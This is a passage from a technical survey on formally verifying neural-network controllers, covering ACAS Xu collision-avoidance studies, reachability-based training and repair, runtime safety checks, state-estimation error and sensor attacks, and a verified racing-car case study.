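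If no states remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision. Bak and Tran then simulate an encounter from such a start without rounding. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft do not collide.

The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. It divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 partitions, one for each combination of position, speeds, heading, last advisory and type of vertical motion. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions from the same starting states.

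In one of these encounters, the own aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, more worrying encounter, the own aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path, and there would have been no collision without the system. The networks turned it back, and the two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

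Many failures involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in this range, using a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. When they simulated the original networks just below this range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision.

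The proof does not apply to the original networks, because the exact state and the rounded state can lead to different commands near a boundary between two advisories. A developer could install the rounding step on the aircraft so that the proof would apply to the system in use. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance only slightly.

The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a collision could occur between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. The counterexamples are still valid, because the aircraft in them are too close at the moment of a check.

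They also tried to find the failures by random simulation, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each type of vertical motion:

| | Same altitude throughout | Altitudes converging |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found backwards | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

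When the aircraft were converging in altitude, 150 million simulations produced about seven collisions in total, so a single batch would most likely have produced none. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, the simulations produced collisions only with intruders flying faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at the values from the HorizontalCAS study, they proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for HorizontalCAS, even though Bak and Tran's networks were larger. The cell analysis, however, covers the networks without rounding.

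### Whether the table would have failed too

Bak and Tran replayed the failures on the original networks but don't report replaying them on the table, so the collisions show that the networks are unsafe, but not that compressing the table made them unsafe. Jeannin and colleagues had found unsafe advisories in the related ACAS Xa table, which involved no network.

Some of the failures may plausibly come from the table. When the slow aircraft collided even though it turned as soon as the intruder came into range, Bak and Tran suggested extending the range, which would mean retraining the networks on more distant encounters. A more faithful copy of the table with the same range might not have prevented the collision.

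Another failure looks more like a fault of the networks. In the encounter with the slow intruder, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the networks' input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Running the table through the same encounters would show whether each failure comes from the table, which would then need redesigning, or from the networks, which would need retraining.

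### Comparing the network with the table, box by box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) takes the lookup table as the specification and proves that the compressed system respects it, but does not examine whether the aircraft collide.

The grid of the table divides the state space into boxes. For each box, they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners and use verification tools to find every advisory that the networks can give anywhere inside. The box passes if

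advisories of the networks ⊆ advisories of the table.

In 87 per cent of the boxes the table has only one advisory, so the networks must give that one. In the other boxes they may give any of the advisories at the box's corners, wherever the aircraft is in the box.

A fast tool that overestimates the networks' possible outputs handled the easy boxes in about a quarter of an hour. Exact tools needed 48 to 63 hours for the rest, which lay mostly where the table entry is an avoidance turn. For any box that fails the check, the on-board system keeps the original table entries and uses them instead of the networks. Majumdar and colleagues used their lists of exceptions in much the same way, but they compared individual states, while this check covers every point in a box.

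The exceptions take up little memory if the networks are accurate. Damour and colleagues needed 974 kilobytes for the 45 networks from earlier research, which means about 40,000 failed boxes at 24 bytes per box. They needed about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes, for each of two designs they trained themselves. The older networks copied an early version of the table, which may explain part of the difference. Pagetti (2023), in slides on the same hybrid design, reports that replacing the table with networks reduces memory from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes.

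The check covered 304,000 boxes, for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft would get similar advisories. This argument does not prove anything about other speeds. Including all speeds would require almost 37 billion boxes.

Where the check applies, it shows that the networks give only advisories that the table gives at a nearby grid point. If the table steers an aircraft into a collision, the compressed system may do the same and still pass the check.

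### Checking the network against a control envelope

A developer can use a control envelope to prove that a network avoids collisions by checking its decisions one at a time. In the lane example, the overcorrecting student u = −2x exceeds teacher A's error margin, but its action stays within the envelope's limits, −0.9 − 1.2x and 0.9 − 1.2x, throughout the safe set. That is enough to prove it safe for unlimited time.

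Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied a version of this idea to collision avoidance. To search for unsafe advisories with Reluplex, a tool that accepts only linear conditions, they approximated the safe region of each advisory with straight edges.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from an envelope that someone has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, a language for programs that contain both decisions and differential equations. From this proof they obtain two formulas. I(x) describes an invariant set of states, and E(x, u) states that the envelope allows action u in state x. A verification tool then searches for a state with

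I(x) true and E(x, π_θ(x)) false,

that is, an invariant state in which the network's action is outside the envelope. If no such state exists, the network never takes the plant out of the invariant set, so it is safe for unlimited time. Because the envelope's proof already covers the motion, the tool has to examine only the network.

Teuber and colleagues first tried this on adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and p is the gap between them. If v is the rate at which the gap changes and B the strongest braking, the invariant requires p ≥ v²/(2B), which leaves enough room to stop closing the gap. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to hold its speed for the next T seconds if

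p + Tv > v²/(2B),

so that full braking will still be enough afterwards. They used B = 100 and T = 0.1. With the gap closing at 20 units per second, braking takes 2 units of distance and waiting costs another 2, so the car may hold its speed only if the gap is larger than 4.

The condition is nonlinear because it contains the square of v, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight lines, use an existing verifier to find the regions where the network might violate the condition, and then check each region exactly. A ReLU network is linear within each of these regions, so the exact check involves only a few variables.

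The cruise control networks were trained by reinforcement learning, not by copying a teacher. The larger one chose unsafe actions in about 3 per cent of the states, and some of these actions led to crashes. Further training produced a new version, which the tool proved safe in 124 seconds for the whole invariant set except a small region at very short distances. Of four closed-loop tools tried on 0.009 per cent of these states, only one produced a proof, which covered 0.1 seconds of driving and took 711 seconds.

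For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues used the envelope of Jeannin and colleagues to check eight networks that give vertical advisories. Each network handles one previous advisory and has 270 neurons. With an intruder in level flight, the results were as follows:

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 hours |
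| Descend or climb at 1,500 ft/min | Both unsafe | 49,428 and 34,658 | 5.5 and 5.2 hours |
| Four stronger descents and climbs | All unsafe | 5,259 to 11,323 each | 3.7 to 4.9 hours |

In one unsafe case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network reversed this to a descent advisory, which led to a collision six seconds later. One of the two proofs needed the exact check, because the straight-line approximations alone produced false counterexamples for the "do not climb" network.

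The two proofs do not show that a whole encounter is safe. Once one of these networks issues a climb advisory, for example, a different network selects the next advisory, and the other six networks all failed the check. The check also does not cover "clear of conflict", so a network that never gave an alert would pass. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two successful networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

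### What each study proved

| Study | System checked | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | ACAS Xa table | Advisory safe, or no safe alternative, at 97.7% of grid points | Straight flight, grid points only |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | Networks of two open-source stand-ins | No collisions, for unlimited time | Level intruder, or one pair of fixed speeds |
| Katz and colleagues | Networks inspired by ACAS X | Upper bounds on collision probability | Assumed probabilities of each motion |
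| Bak and Tran | 45 early ACAS Xu networks | Collisions in the original system, and none in the rounded system if the own aircraft is fast | Ideal conditions, one check per second |
| Damour and colleagues | ACAS Xu networks with some table entries | Only advisories that the table gives nearby | One pair of speeds, table not proved safe |
| Teuber and colleagues | Eight networks for vertical advisories | Two stay within the envelope and six do not | Level intruder, "clear of conflict" ignored |

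Julian and Kochenderfer proved their vertical networks safe, while Teuber and colleagues found most of theirs unsafe. These results do not conflict, because Teuber and colleagues examined larger networks and started from every state in the invariant set, including states that the system might never reach from the edge of its range. Their envelope also assumes that the pilot keeps following an advisory, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's forward analysis allows the networks to change the advisory a second later.

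None of the studies gets from a verified teacher to a verified copy. The comparison by Damour and colleagues would prove collision avoidance if every advisory the table gives at a box's corners were safe throughout the box. Jeannin and colleagues made a similar comparison between a table and an envelope, but for climbs and descents instead of turns, and only at the grid points.

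## Repairing the network or restoring the teacher's safeguards

When an error bound or a closed-loop proof fails, the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe but too hard to analyse. The developer can continue training with the proof as a target, change the network's actions only where the proof failed, or leave the network unchanged and check each action before it reaches the plant.

### Training with reachable sets

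Ordinary training corrects a student at sampled states, but a proof must cover whole sets of states. Shen and Chou trained networks to have tight enclosures. A developer can also penalise any unsafe part of the enclosure. In the lane example, a vehicle at the edge of the safe set can move to 1.02 under the student u = −0.28x. Penalising the excess over 1 strengthens the correction until it reaches −0.3x. A penalty on sampled states would respond only to samples beyond 0.978, from which the vehicle can leave the safe set in one step.

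Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train networks entirely with such penalties. At each training step, they compute a box that encloses the reachable states for every time step. The loss penalizes the boxes' overlap with obstacles, their distance from the goal and their volume. The volume term makes verification easier. A network trained with a high weight on this term steered a simulated vehicle almost identically to one trained with a low weight, but its boxes were much smaller.

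Another term favours boxes that stop moving. In one test, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the earlier box. But this box was about 5.5 units long and the goal region was only 1 unit long, so the proof does not guarantee that the vehicle stays at the goal.

The final boxes missed all obstacles for 24 steps for a vehicle with three state variables and for 20 steps for a quadrotor with six. This proves safety for those steps, on a model without disturbances. The penalties alone don't guarantee safety, because training may produce a small overlap with an obstacle if that brings the system closer to the goal. Chaudhury and colleagues leave combining the method with imitation learning to future work.

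The boxes tend to get looser as the horizon grows. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore train the network to be safe for one step, then two, and so on. Training it to be safe at step 30 may make it unsafe at step 10, so they store the starting regions that came close to danger and keep training on them. If some regions still fail after training, they train another network for those regions and choose between the networks by starting state. In the four simpler tasks below, one to four networks were enough.

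| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of five other methods | Reward, and best reward of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214, 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401, 393 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401, 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364, 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122, 145 |

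These step counts require a safety proof for every starting state. In lane following, the verifier could prove one of the other networks safe for 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the starting regions, but for only 7 steps from all of them. Most of the tenfold improvement in that task therefore comes from covering the last 0.2 per cent of regions, and achieving it reduced the reward by almost half.

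The proof covers a limited number of steps and applies to a neural network model of the plant, not the plant itself. Wu and colleagues also simulated ten million starting states per task for 500 steps and found no violations, but beyond the proved horizon these simulations are only test evidence.

### Training towards a sequence of safe sets

Before training begins, a developer can also compute where the plant should go. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) plan a route to the target, then compute backward reachable sets along it, starting from the target. These sets contain states from which the plant can reach the target safely, unlike the backward reachable tube, whose states lead to danger. From every state in one set, some action takes the plant into the next set under every allowed disturbance.

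An existing controller finds this action by solving an optimisation problem at each step. Xu and colleagues replace it with neural networks, one for each time step. The loss measures how far the next state lies from the centre of the next set, scaled so that 1 marks the set's edge after shrinking it to leave room for the disturbance. If this distance were at most 1 for every state in every set, the networks would have the same guarantee as the sets. But Xu and colleagues train on only 70 states per time step and say that the networks have no formal guarantee.

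Their final claim is statistical. On a simulated car with three state variables, they ran 1,000 tests on each of three routes, and every run avoided the obstacles and reached the target. They used conformal prediction, which compares a new run with earlier ones, to conclude that another run is safe with 99.9 per cent confidence. If 1,001 runs come from the same distribution, the last has at most one chance in 1,001 of being worse than all the others.

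That figure is an average over all possible random test sets. For a single network, 1,000 runs without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that its success rate is at least 99.5 per cent. Both figures assume random disturbances drawn independently at each step, so neither applies to a constant disturbance.

### Restricting the weights

In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) restrict the network's weights to obtain a proof that holds for unlimited time. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the action at state x is Kx + b for some fixed gain K and offset b. They divide the state space into cells, and the possible gains and offsets into blocks. For each cell and block, a reachability tool encloses all the states the plant can reach in one step from that cell under any gain and offset in the block.

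The method first discards every cell where every block could lead to an obstacle. It then discards any cell where every block could lead to an obstacle or a discarded cell, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to discard. Each remaining cell has at least one block that keeps the plant within the remaining cells.

In the lane example, with b set to zero, the method rejects the block of gains from −0.4 to −0.2 for the cell from 0.5 to 1, because a gain of −0.2 can move the vehicle from 1 to 1.1. This also rules out Teacher B's gain of −0.3, which is safe. With smaller blocks, the range from −0.4 to −0.3 passes.

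Each remaining cell gets its own small network, trained on the teacher's actions. A linear program then adjusts the last layer's weights so that every linear piece in the cell uses a gain and an offset from the chosen block, while limiting the change in the network's output. This adjustment covers every state in the cell, whereas Cao and Borrelli's projection moves actions at the training states.

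For a wheeled robot with three state variables, Sun and Shoukry used a predictive controller as the teacher and divided two obstacle courses into 552 and 904 cells. They trained three ordinary imitators of different sizes on the same data. For each imitator, they found starting states that led to a collision, while the restricted networks avoided the obstacles from the same states. The restricted networks are proven safe, but the proof covers the robot's position only at each control update. The developer must check separately that the robot reaches the goal, and if a cell fails this check, can retrain that cell's network alone.

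The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a simple linear plant, going from two variables to ten increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time needed to find the possible transitions between them from less than a second to 2.7 hours.

### Repairing a network after a failed proof

A developer may prefer to keep a trained network and correct only its faults. The action to correct often comes earlier than the last one before the violation. Suppose the steering in the lane example is limited to |u| ≤ 0.2, and a student at x = 0.45 steers inwards by only 0.1. The worst push takes the vehicle to 0.54, beyond the recoverable limit of 0.5. Under a steady push it leaves the lane 14 steps later, even if the student steers fully inwards from then on, so the repair has to change the action at 0.45.

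Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, search for such earlier actions with a method called ReachECO. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and use one fixed action in each. Their networks consist of small lookup tables, which developers can train by gradient descent and then run as a digital circuit. The repair works as follows:

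1. Enclose the reachable states step by step until a box can reach an unsafe state.
2. Try other actions in that box's cell, and keep those from which the plant can continue safely past the failure.
3. If no action works, go back one step and search again, with one more step to cover.
4. Choose one action per cell that repairs all the failures found so far, staying close to the original actions.
5. Resume verification from the earliest step that the change affects.

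The method stops at a chosen horizon. It stops earlier if the next reachable set lies inside the current one, because that proves safety for unlimited time. If it finds no repair even at the starting states, it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method certifies is safe in the model. They also prove that the search always ends, provided the solver that chooses the actions finds a solution whenever one exists.

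Fine-tuning the network to correct one counterexample can create a new fault elsewhere, because the changed weights affect its output in many states. Repeated rounds of fine-tuning may therefore never end. Changing the action in a single cell leaves the actions in all other cells as they were, but it can send the plant into states it did not visit before, where the old actions may be unsafe. The method therefore verifies the controller again after each change. Two failures may also require different actions in the same cell, so the method chooses the repaired actions jointly and, if they conflict, searches for an earlier step at which to intervene.

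One study compared repair methods on adaptive cruise control. Some methods were given the exact boundary of the states from which braking can still prevent a collision, while two others were given only the definition of a collision.

| Method | Boundary given | Certified | Time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning, same type of network | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
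| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Local patches, ReLU network | Yes | Verifier could not handle the patched network | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

Knowing the boundary of the lost states makes much of the search unnecessary. With a smaller set of starting states, repair took 163 seconds when the method kept no record of lost states, 29 seconds when it learned them during repair, and 3 seconds when it knew their exact boundary. A teacher from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability already comes with this boundary.

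No tool in the 2025 competition could verify the spacecraft docking benchmark for the full starting set. Using this type of controller, Kresse and colleagues certified three networks from a larger starting set until docking, which took more than 850 steps. One network needed no repair, another needed changes in 5 cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. The simple form of the controller accounts for part of this success, since one network passed without repair.

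Some repairs may address violations that come from a loose enclosure of the reachable states rather than a real fault. A simulated car hit nothing in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, including several that the simulated runs almost never entered.

These controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, not copied from a verified teacher. For a copied controller, the teacher's action would be a natural candidate in step 2, much as Damour and colleagues kept the original table entries for boxes that failed their check. That action would have to be safe throughout the cell, because the repaired controller can use only one action there.

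### The stored plan that a student lacks

A predictive teacher can always fall back on the rest of its previous plan, extended by the terminal control law. A student that copies only the first action has neither this fallback plan nor a test for rejecting bad actions.

The developer can restore both by training the student to output the whole sequence of actions. At each control update, the on-board computer then does the following:

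1. **Propose.** The network suggests a sequence of actions from the current state.
2. **Verify.** A simulation on the plant model checks that the sequence respects the limits and ends in the terminal set.
3. **Apply.** If the sequence passes, the computer applies its first action and stores the rest, with one action from the terminal law added at the end.
4. **Fall back.** If it fails, the computer applies the next action of the stored plan and extends that plan in the same way.

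In the lane example with calm air, suppose steering is limited to 0.2, plans have two steps and the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.5. From x = 0.6, the plan (−0.2, −0.2) leads to 0.52 and then 0.424, which is inside the terminal set, so the plan passes. After the first action, the vehicle is at 0.52 and the computer still has the plan's second action, −0.2, stored. The network now outputs the plan (0, −0.2), which leads to 0.624 and then 0.549, outside the terminal set. The computer rejects this plan and applies the stored action.

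The rejected plan was not dangerous, because full steering could still bring the vehicle back from 0.624 in calm air. The check rejects any plan it cannot prove safe within the horizon. With disturbances, it must also use tightened limits.

Hose and colleagues (2023) call a predictive student with this check a safety-augmented neural network. They also reject any plan with a higher objective value than the stored one, so the argument that the plant settles at its target still holds. The check requires one network evaluation and one simulation of the plan, but no optimisation.

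The system must have a verified plan before it starts, because the first proposal may fail. The slow teacher can compute this plan while the plant is still in a safe resting state.

### Checking actions against a formula

If the teacher's proof supplies a control envelope, the computer can check a single action without a stored plan. An earlier student of teacher A steered by +0.1 in a narrow band around x = 0.95. At x = 0.95, the envelope allows only actions from −2.04 to −0.24, so a runtime monitor would reject +0.1 and apply teacher A's action, −0.855, instead.

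The cruise control envelope that Teuber and colleagues used can serve as a monitor in the same way, with full braking as the fallback. The monitor checks the envelope's condition only in the current state, which takes a few multiplications regardless of the network's size.

The fallback controller must be simple enough to run on board. Full braking or a linear law like teacher A can serve as the fallback, but a predictive controller that was too slow to deploy cannot do so for the network that copies it. Kresse and colleagues mention a design by Corsi and colleagues that saves further time by using verification before deployment to identify the regions where the monitor has to be active.

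Other checks apply to a robot's planned trajectory. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) list two, RTD and ARMOUR, which test whether the states reachable along each candidate trajectory touch an obstacle. They caution that a formal check can be trusted only if its state estimates and its assumptions about the robot's motion are accurate.

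### Certified tracking of generative planners

Generative planners, such as diffusion models and vision-language models, can have millions of parameters, far too many for network verification. They can produce many routes from an image or an instruction. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) verify the routes without verifying the planner.

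They take one route from the planner and treat it as fixed. A small network, usually with two layers of eight neurons, steers the vehicle along it. Verification then covers only this network and the vehicle, over all allowed starting states and disturbances. If the enclosure avoids the obstacles and ends in the goal region, the route and its enclosure are stored in a library. In operation, the planner proposes a new route, and the small network follows the most similar route in the library.

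The proof has to be completed before deployment because it takes too long to compute on board. It took about 100 seconds for ten seconds of driving by a simulated wheeled robot, and 36 minutes for five seconds of flight by a quadcopter with twelve state variables. Checking the stored enclosures against newly placed obstacles takes only about 0.12 seconds.

Of the 126 routes a diffusion model planned for a planar quadcopter, 78.5 per cent were safe when the vehicle followed them without feedback, and 94.4 per cent were safe when the small network tracked them. When a vision-language model planned for the wheeled robot, only 16 per cent of 50 tracked routes were safe. The library routes were safe from every starting state in the certified set, as the proof requires.

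The drawback is less variety, since the vehicle can follow only stored routes. Nath and colleagues bound how many routes a developer must sample for the library to probably contain a good substitute for a new one. If a random route is close enough to the new one with probability p, and any route that close can also be certified, then ln(1/α)/p samples give a suitable match with probability at least 1 − α. For p = 0.05 and α = 0.01, that is 93 samples. The result assumes a plant without disturbances. It concerns only how closely the vehicle imitates the planner, and even a poor match is safe to follow.

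The proof covers the vehicle only until the route ends. Unlike a predictive controller's stored plan, a library route has no terminal law to keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, so by then the vehicle needs another certified route or a safe way to stop.

### Who provides the guarantee, and at what cost

With a runtime check, safety comes from the check and the fallback. The system would be just as safe if the network produced random numbers, although the check would reject most of them. The developer can therefore retrain or replace the network without a new safety proof, as long as the check, the fallback and the plant stay the same.

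The student's accuracy still determines performance. In the water tank study by Wang and colleagues, most of the student's uncorrected plans broke the limits, so a check that only accepted or rejected them would usually have used the fallback. If the computer rejects every proposal for a whole horizon, the stored plan runs out and only the terminal law remains, so the plant stays safe but may stop doing useful work.

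The check must also finish in time. Even a fast network can occasionally miss its deadline, as the one for the impact wrench did. If a stored action is ready, the computer can treat a late answer as a rejection, so the delay reduces performance but not safety. A separate timer must apply the stored action, because a delayed program cannot reliably interrupt itself.

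## Checking what changes at deployment

A runtime check works only with correct measurements and a correct plant model. The proofs similarly assume that the controller receives the true state, that the plant follows its model within the disturbance bound, that each action takes effect on time, and that the computer evaluates the network exactly. The running system can break any of these assumptions even if the proof is correct.

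### When the student receives an estimate

The error margin limits the difference between the student's action and the teacher's action in the true state x. On board, the student receives an estimate x̂ from the sensors. Suppose x̂ is within δ of x, the student's Lipschitz constant is L_S and its largest imitation error is ē. Then

|π_θ(x̂) − π_T(x)| ≤ |π_θ(x̂) − π_θ(x)| + |π_θ(x) − π_T(x)| ≤ L_S·δ + ē.

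A Lipschitz constant of 5 and a state error of 0.02 therefore add 0.1 to the action error. A student of teacher A with an imitation error of up to 0.2 then has a total error of up to 0.3, half of the 0.6 margin. For the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues, the margin is 0.05, so an extra 0.1 would be twice the margin. Their student has a Lipschitz constant of 3.5, and its certificate already allows for an imitation error of 0.041, so the state error can be at most about 0.0025.

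This calculation gives large bounds for steep networks. With the same state error of 0.02, the obstacle-avoiding network with a constant of 244.3 could change its action by up to 4.9, and its smoother replacement by up to 0.26. The developer can use the teacher's Lipschitz constant instead of the student's, which for teacher A gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The bound on the imitation error must then hold at the estimated state, which may lie slightly outside the safe set.

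A runtime monitor needs a similar correction. The limits of the lane's control envelope shift by 1.2 per unit of offset, so if the offset estimate may be off by up to 0.02, the monitor has to move each limit inwards by 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.024.

### Treating the estimation error as an opponent

A bound based on a Lipschitz constant is conservative because it applies the steepest slope everywhere. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead computes which states are unsafe under the worst-case error in the state estimate.

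Standard Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can't do this directly, because it picks the best action for the true state. Lin and colleagues fix the controller first. The only free inputs are then the disturbance d and the estimation error e, and the closed loop becomes

ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d).

The computation finds the worst d and e at every instant. For a simple control law, it can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes a set containing every action the network might choose within the error bound, and the computation uses the worst action in that set. This can make the computed unsafe set too large, but not too small.

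Lin and colleagues' first test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway extending 10 metres to either side of the centreline. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turned the estimates into a steering command. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. With bounds containing up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, they proved the starting state safe for 20 seconds.

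About one error in 300 exceeded the bound. If the aircraft used one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include such an error. The proof does not cover those runs, although they need not end in an accident. When the bound covered 99.7 per cent of errors, the original controller could no longer be proved safe, but some controllers with other gains could.

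The second test compares a teacher, a predictive controller stored on a grid, with its student, a network trained to imitate it. A simulated rover drives in the dark at 1 metre per second, and its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. The student's unsafe set is consistently larger than the teacher's, partly because of imitation error and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose. A lighting schedule computed from these sets switches the headlights on slightly earlier for the student.

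Random testing was less reliable than the exact calculation. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the teacher from each grid state with randomly drawn errors, and these runs missed many of the unsafe states. But the exact calculation needed a grid of 100 million points, even though it covered only three state variables and time.

### Controllers that steer from images

Lin and colleagues could add the error to the state because their controllers received a state estimate. A network that maps images directly to actions has thousands of inputs, and no formula describes which image the camera produces in each state. Cosner and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their barrier-based student, whose Lipschitz constant had to include the camera.

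Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, avoid analysing the image network. They make small copies of it that receive the true state, and verify those:

1. Train small networks to imitate the image controller, with the distillation method that Fan and colleagues used to keep the Lipschitz constant low.
2. Compute the reachable sets of the plant under the small networks.
3. Simulate both controllers from 60 random starting states in each region, and record the largest distance between the two runs from each start.
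4. Sort the 60 distances and widen the reachable sets by the 58th smallest.

The rank comes from conformal prediction and is 95 per cent of 61, rounded up to 58. This guarantees that a single new run of the image controller stays inside the widened sets with a probability of at least 95 per cent, provided its starting state comes from the same distribution as the samples.

This probability is an average over random samples, as is the conformal guarantee of Xu and colleagues. In about one in twenty draws of 60 starting states, the true share of covered runs falls below 90 per cent. At that rate, coverage would fall below 90 per cent in about three of the 64 regions that Geng and colleagues used for a pendulum.

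Geng and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that with 95 per cent probability the widened sets contain the runs from all starting states. Their proof moves from one random start to all starts without further argument, and this step does not hold in general. Suppose the image controller goes far outside the small network's reachable sets from 3 per cent of the starting states. There is a 73 per cent probability that at most two of the 60 samples start from these states, in which case they do not affect the 58th distance and the widened sets do not contain the bad runs. A developer should therefore claim only that a run from a random start stays inside the widened sets with 95 per cent probability, and not that a whole region of starts is safe.

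In their three simulated tasks, a cell of starting states counted as safe if ten random runs from it all ended in the goal region. The table shows how many of these cells each method verified:

| Task | Sampling alone | Sets widened by distance between runs | Sets widened by difference in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| Car climbing a hill | 47% | 72% | 27% |
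| Pole balanced on a cart | 67% | 75% | 72% |

At least 97.9 per cent of the cells that these methods declared safe were safe in simulation. The method that uses the difference in actions verified fewer cells because it adds uncertainty at every step, which accumulates.

Another option is to model the camera. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a generator network that produces an image from a state and ten numbers representing lighting, road texture and other variations. They then verify the controller and generator together for all values of these numbers, from 2,000 random starting states. Even if every start passes, the method can establish a safety probability of only about 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

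This guarantee requires every real image to lie within a fixed distance of some generated image. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the generated image closest to each test image, but they report the average distance, not the largest. A few unusual images could violate the requirement without changing the average much. Most of their images were also only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale.

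### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker who alters a sensor reading also creates a state error. If the proof treats the error as adversarial, as Lin and colleagues do, it covers every attack that keeps the estimate within δ of the true state, even if the attacker knows the controller and chooses the worst error at each instant. A guarantee for random conditions doesn't cover these attacks, because an attacker can pick the rare conditions in which the controller fails.

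In the lane example, a perfect copy of teacher A can tolerate a position error of up to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If an attacker shifts the reading by 0.8, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the vehicle. The steering is off by 0.72, which together with a push of 0.1 in the same direction moves the vehicle from the centre of the lane to 0.82 and then to 1.07, outside the safe set.

The error from an attack or fault can also start inside the bound and grow past it. Suppose the reading is stuck at zero, so the controller does not steer. Under a steady push of 0.1, the position error grows from 0.1 after one step to 0.74 after five, which is outside the bound.

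For images, the developer has to check whether the bound limits the change in each pixel or the Euclidean size of the whole change. A change of 0.01 in each pixel of a 64 by 64 image is hardly visible, but its Euclidean size is 0.64. With a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the Euclidean norm, the action could change by up to 3.2.

One defence is to compare independent sensors at every update and switch to the fallback controller when they disagree by more than the error bound allows. Neither the fallback nor the check can rely on the manipulated sensor. If both sensors can be wrong in the same way, for example because they use the same radio signal, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct. The developer must also protect the stored network and the fallback software against changes, because the disturbance bound does not cover such changes.

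### A verified racing car that crashed

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues tested verified networks on a real, small racing car that drove through hallways with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. The networks learned to steer by reinforcement learning rather than by copying a teacher, but the proof relied on the same kinds of assumptions.

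The developers modelled the car's motion with four state variables and calculated the length of each sensor ray from the car's position and the walls. They used the tool Verisig to check that the car stayed at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a 20-centimetre-wide range. Verisig could handle around 40 rays, but the real sensor had 1,081. Analysing the network took about a tenth of the time. Most of the time went to the plant and sensor models, because a ray near a corner may hit any of several walls and each case needs its own analysis.

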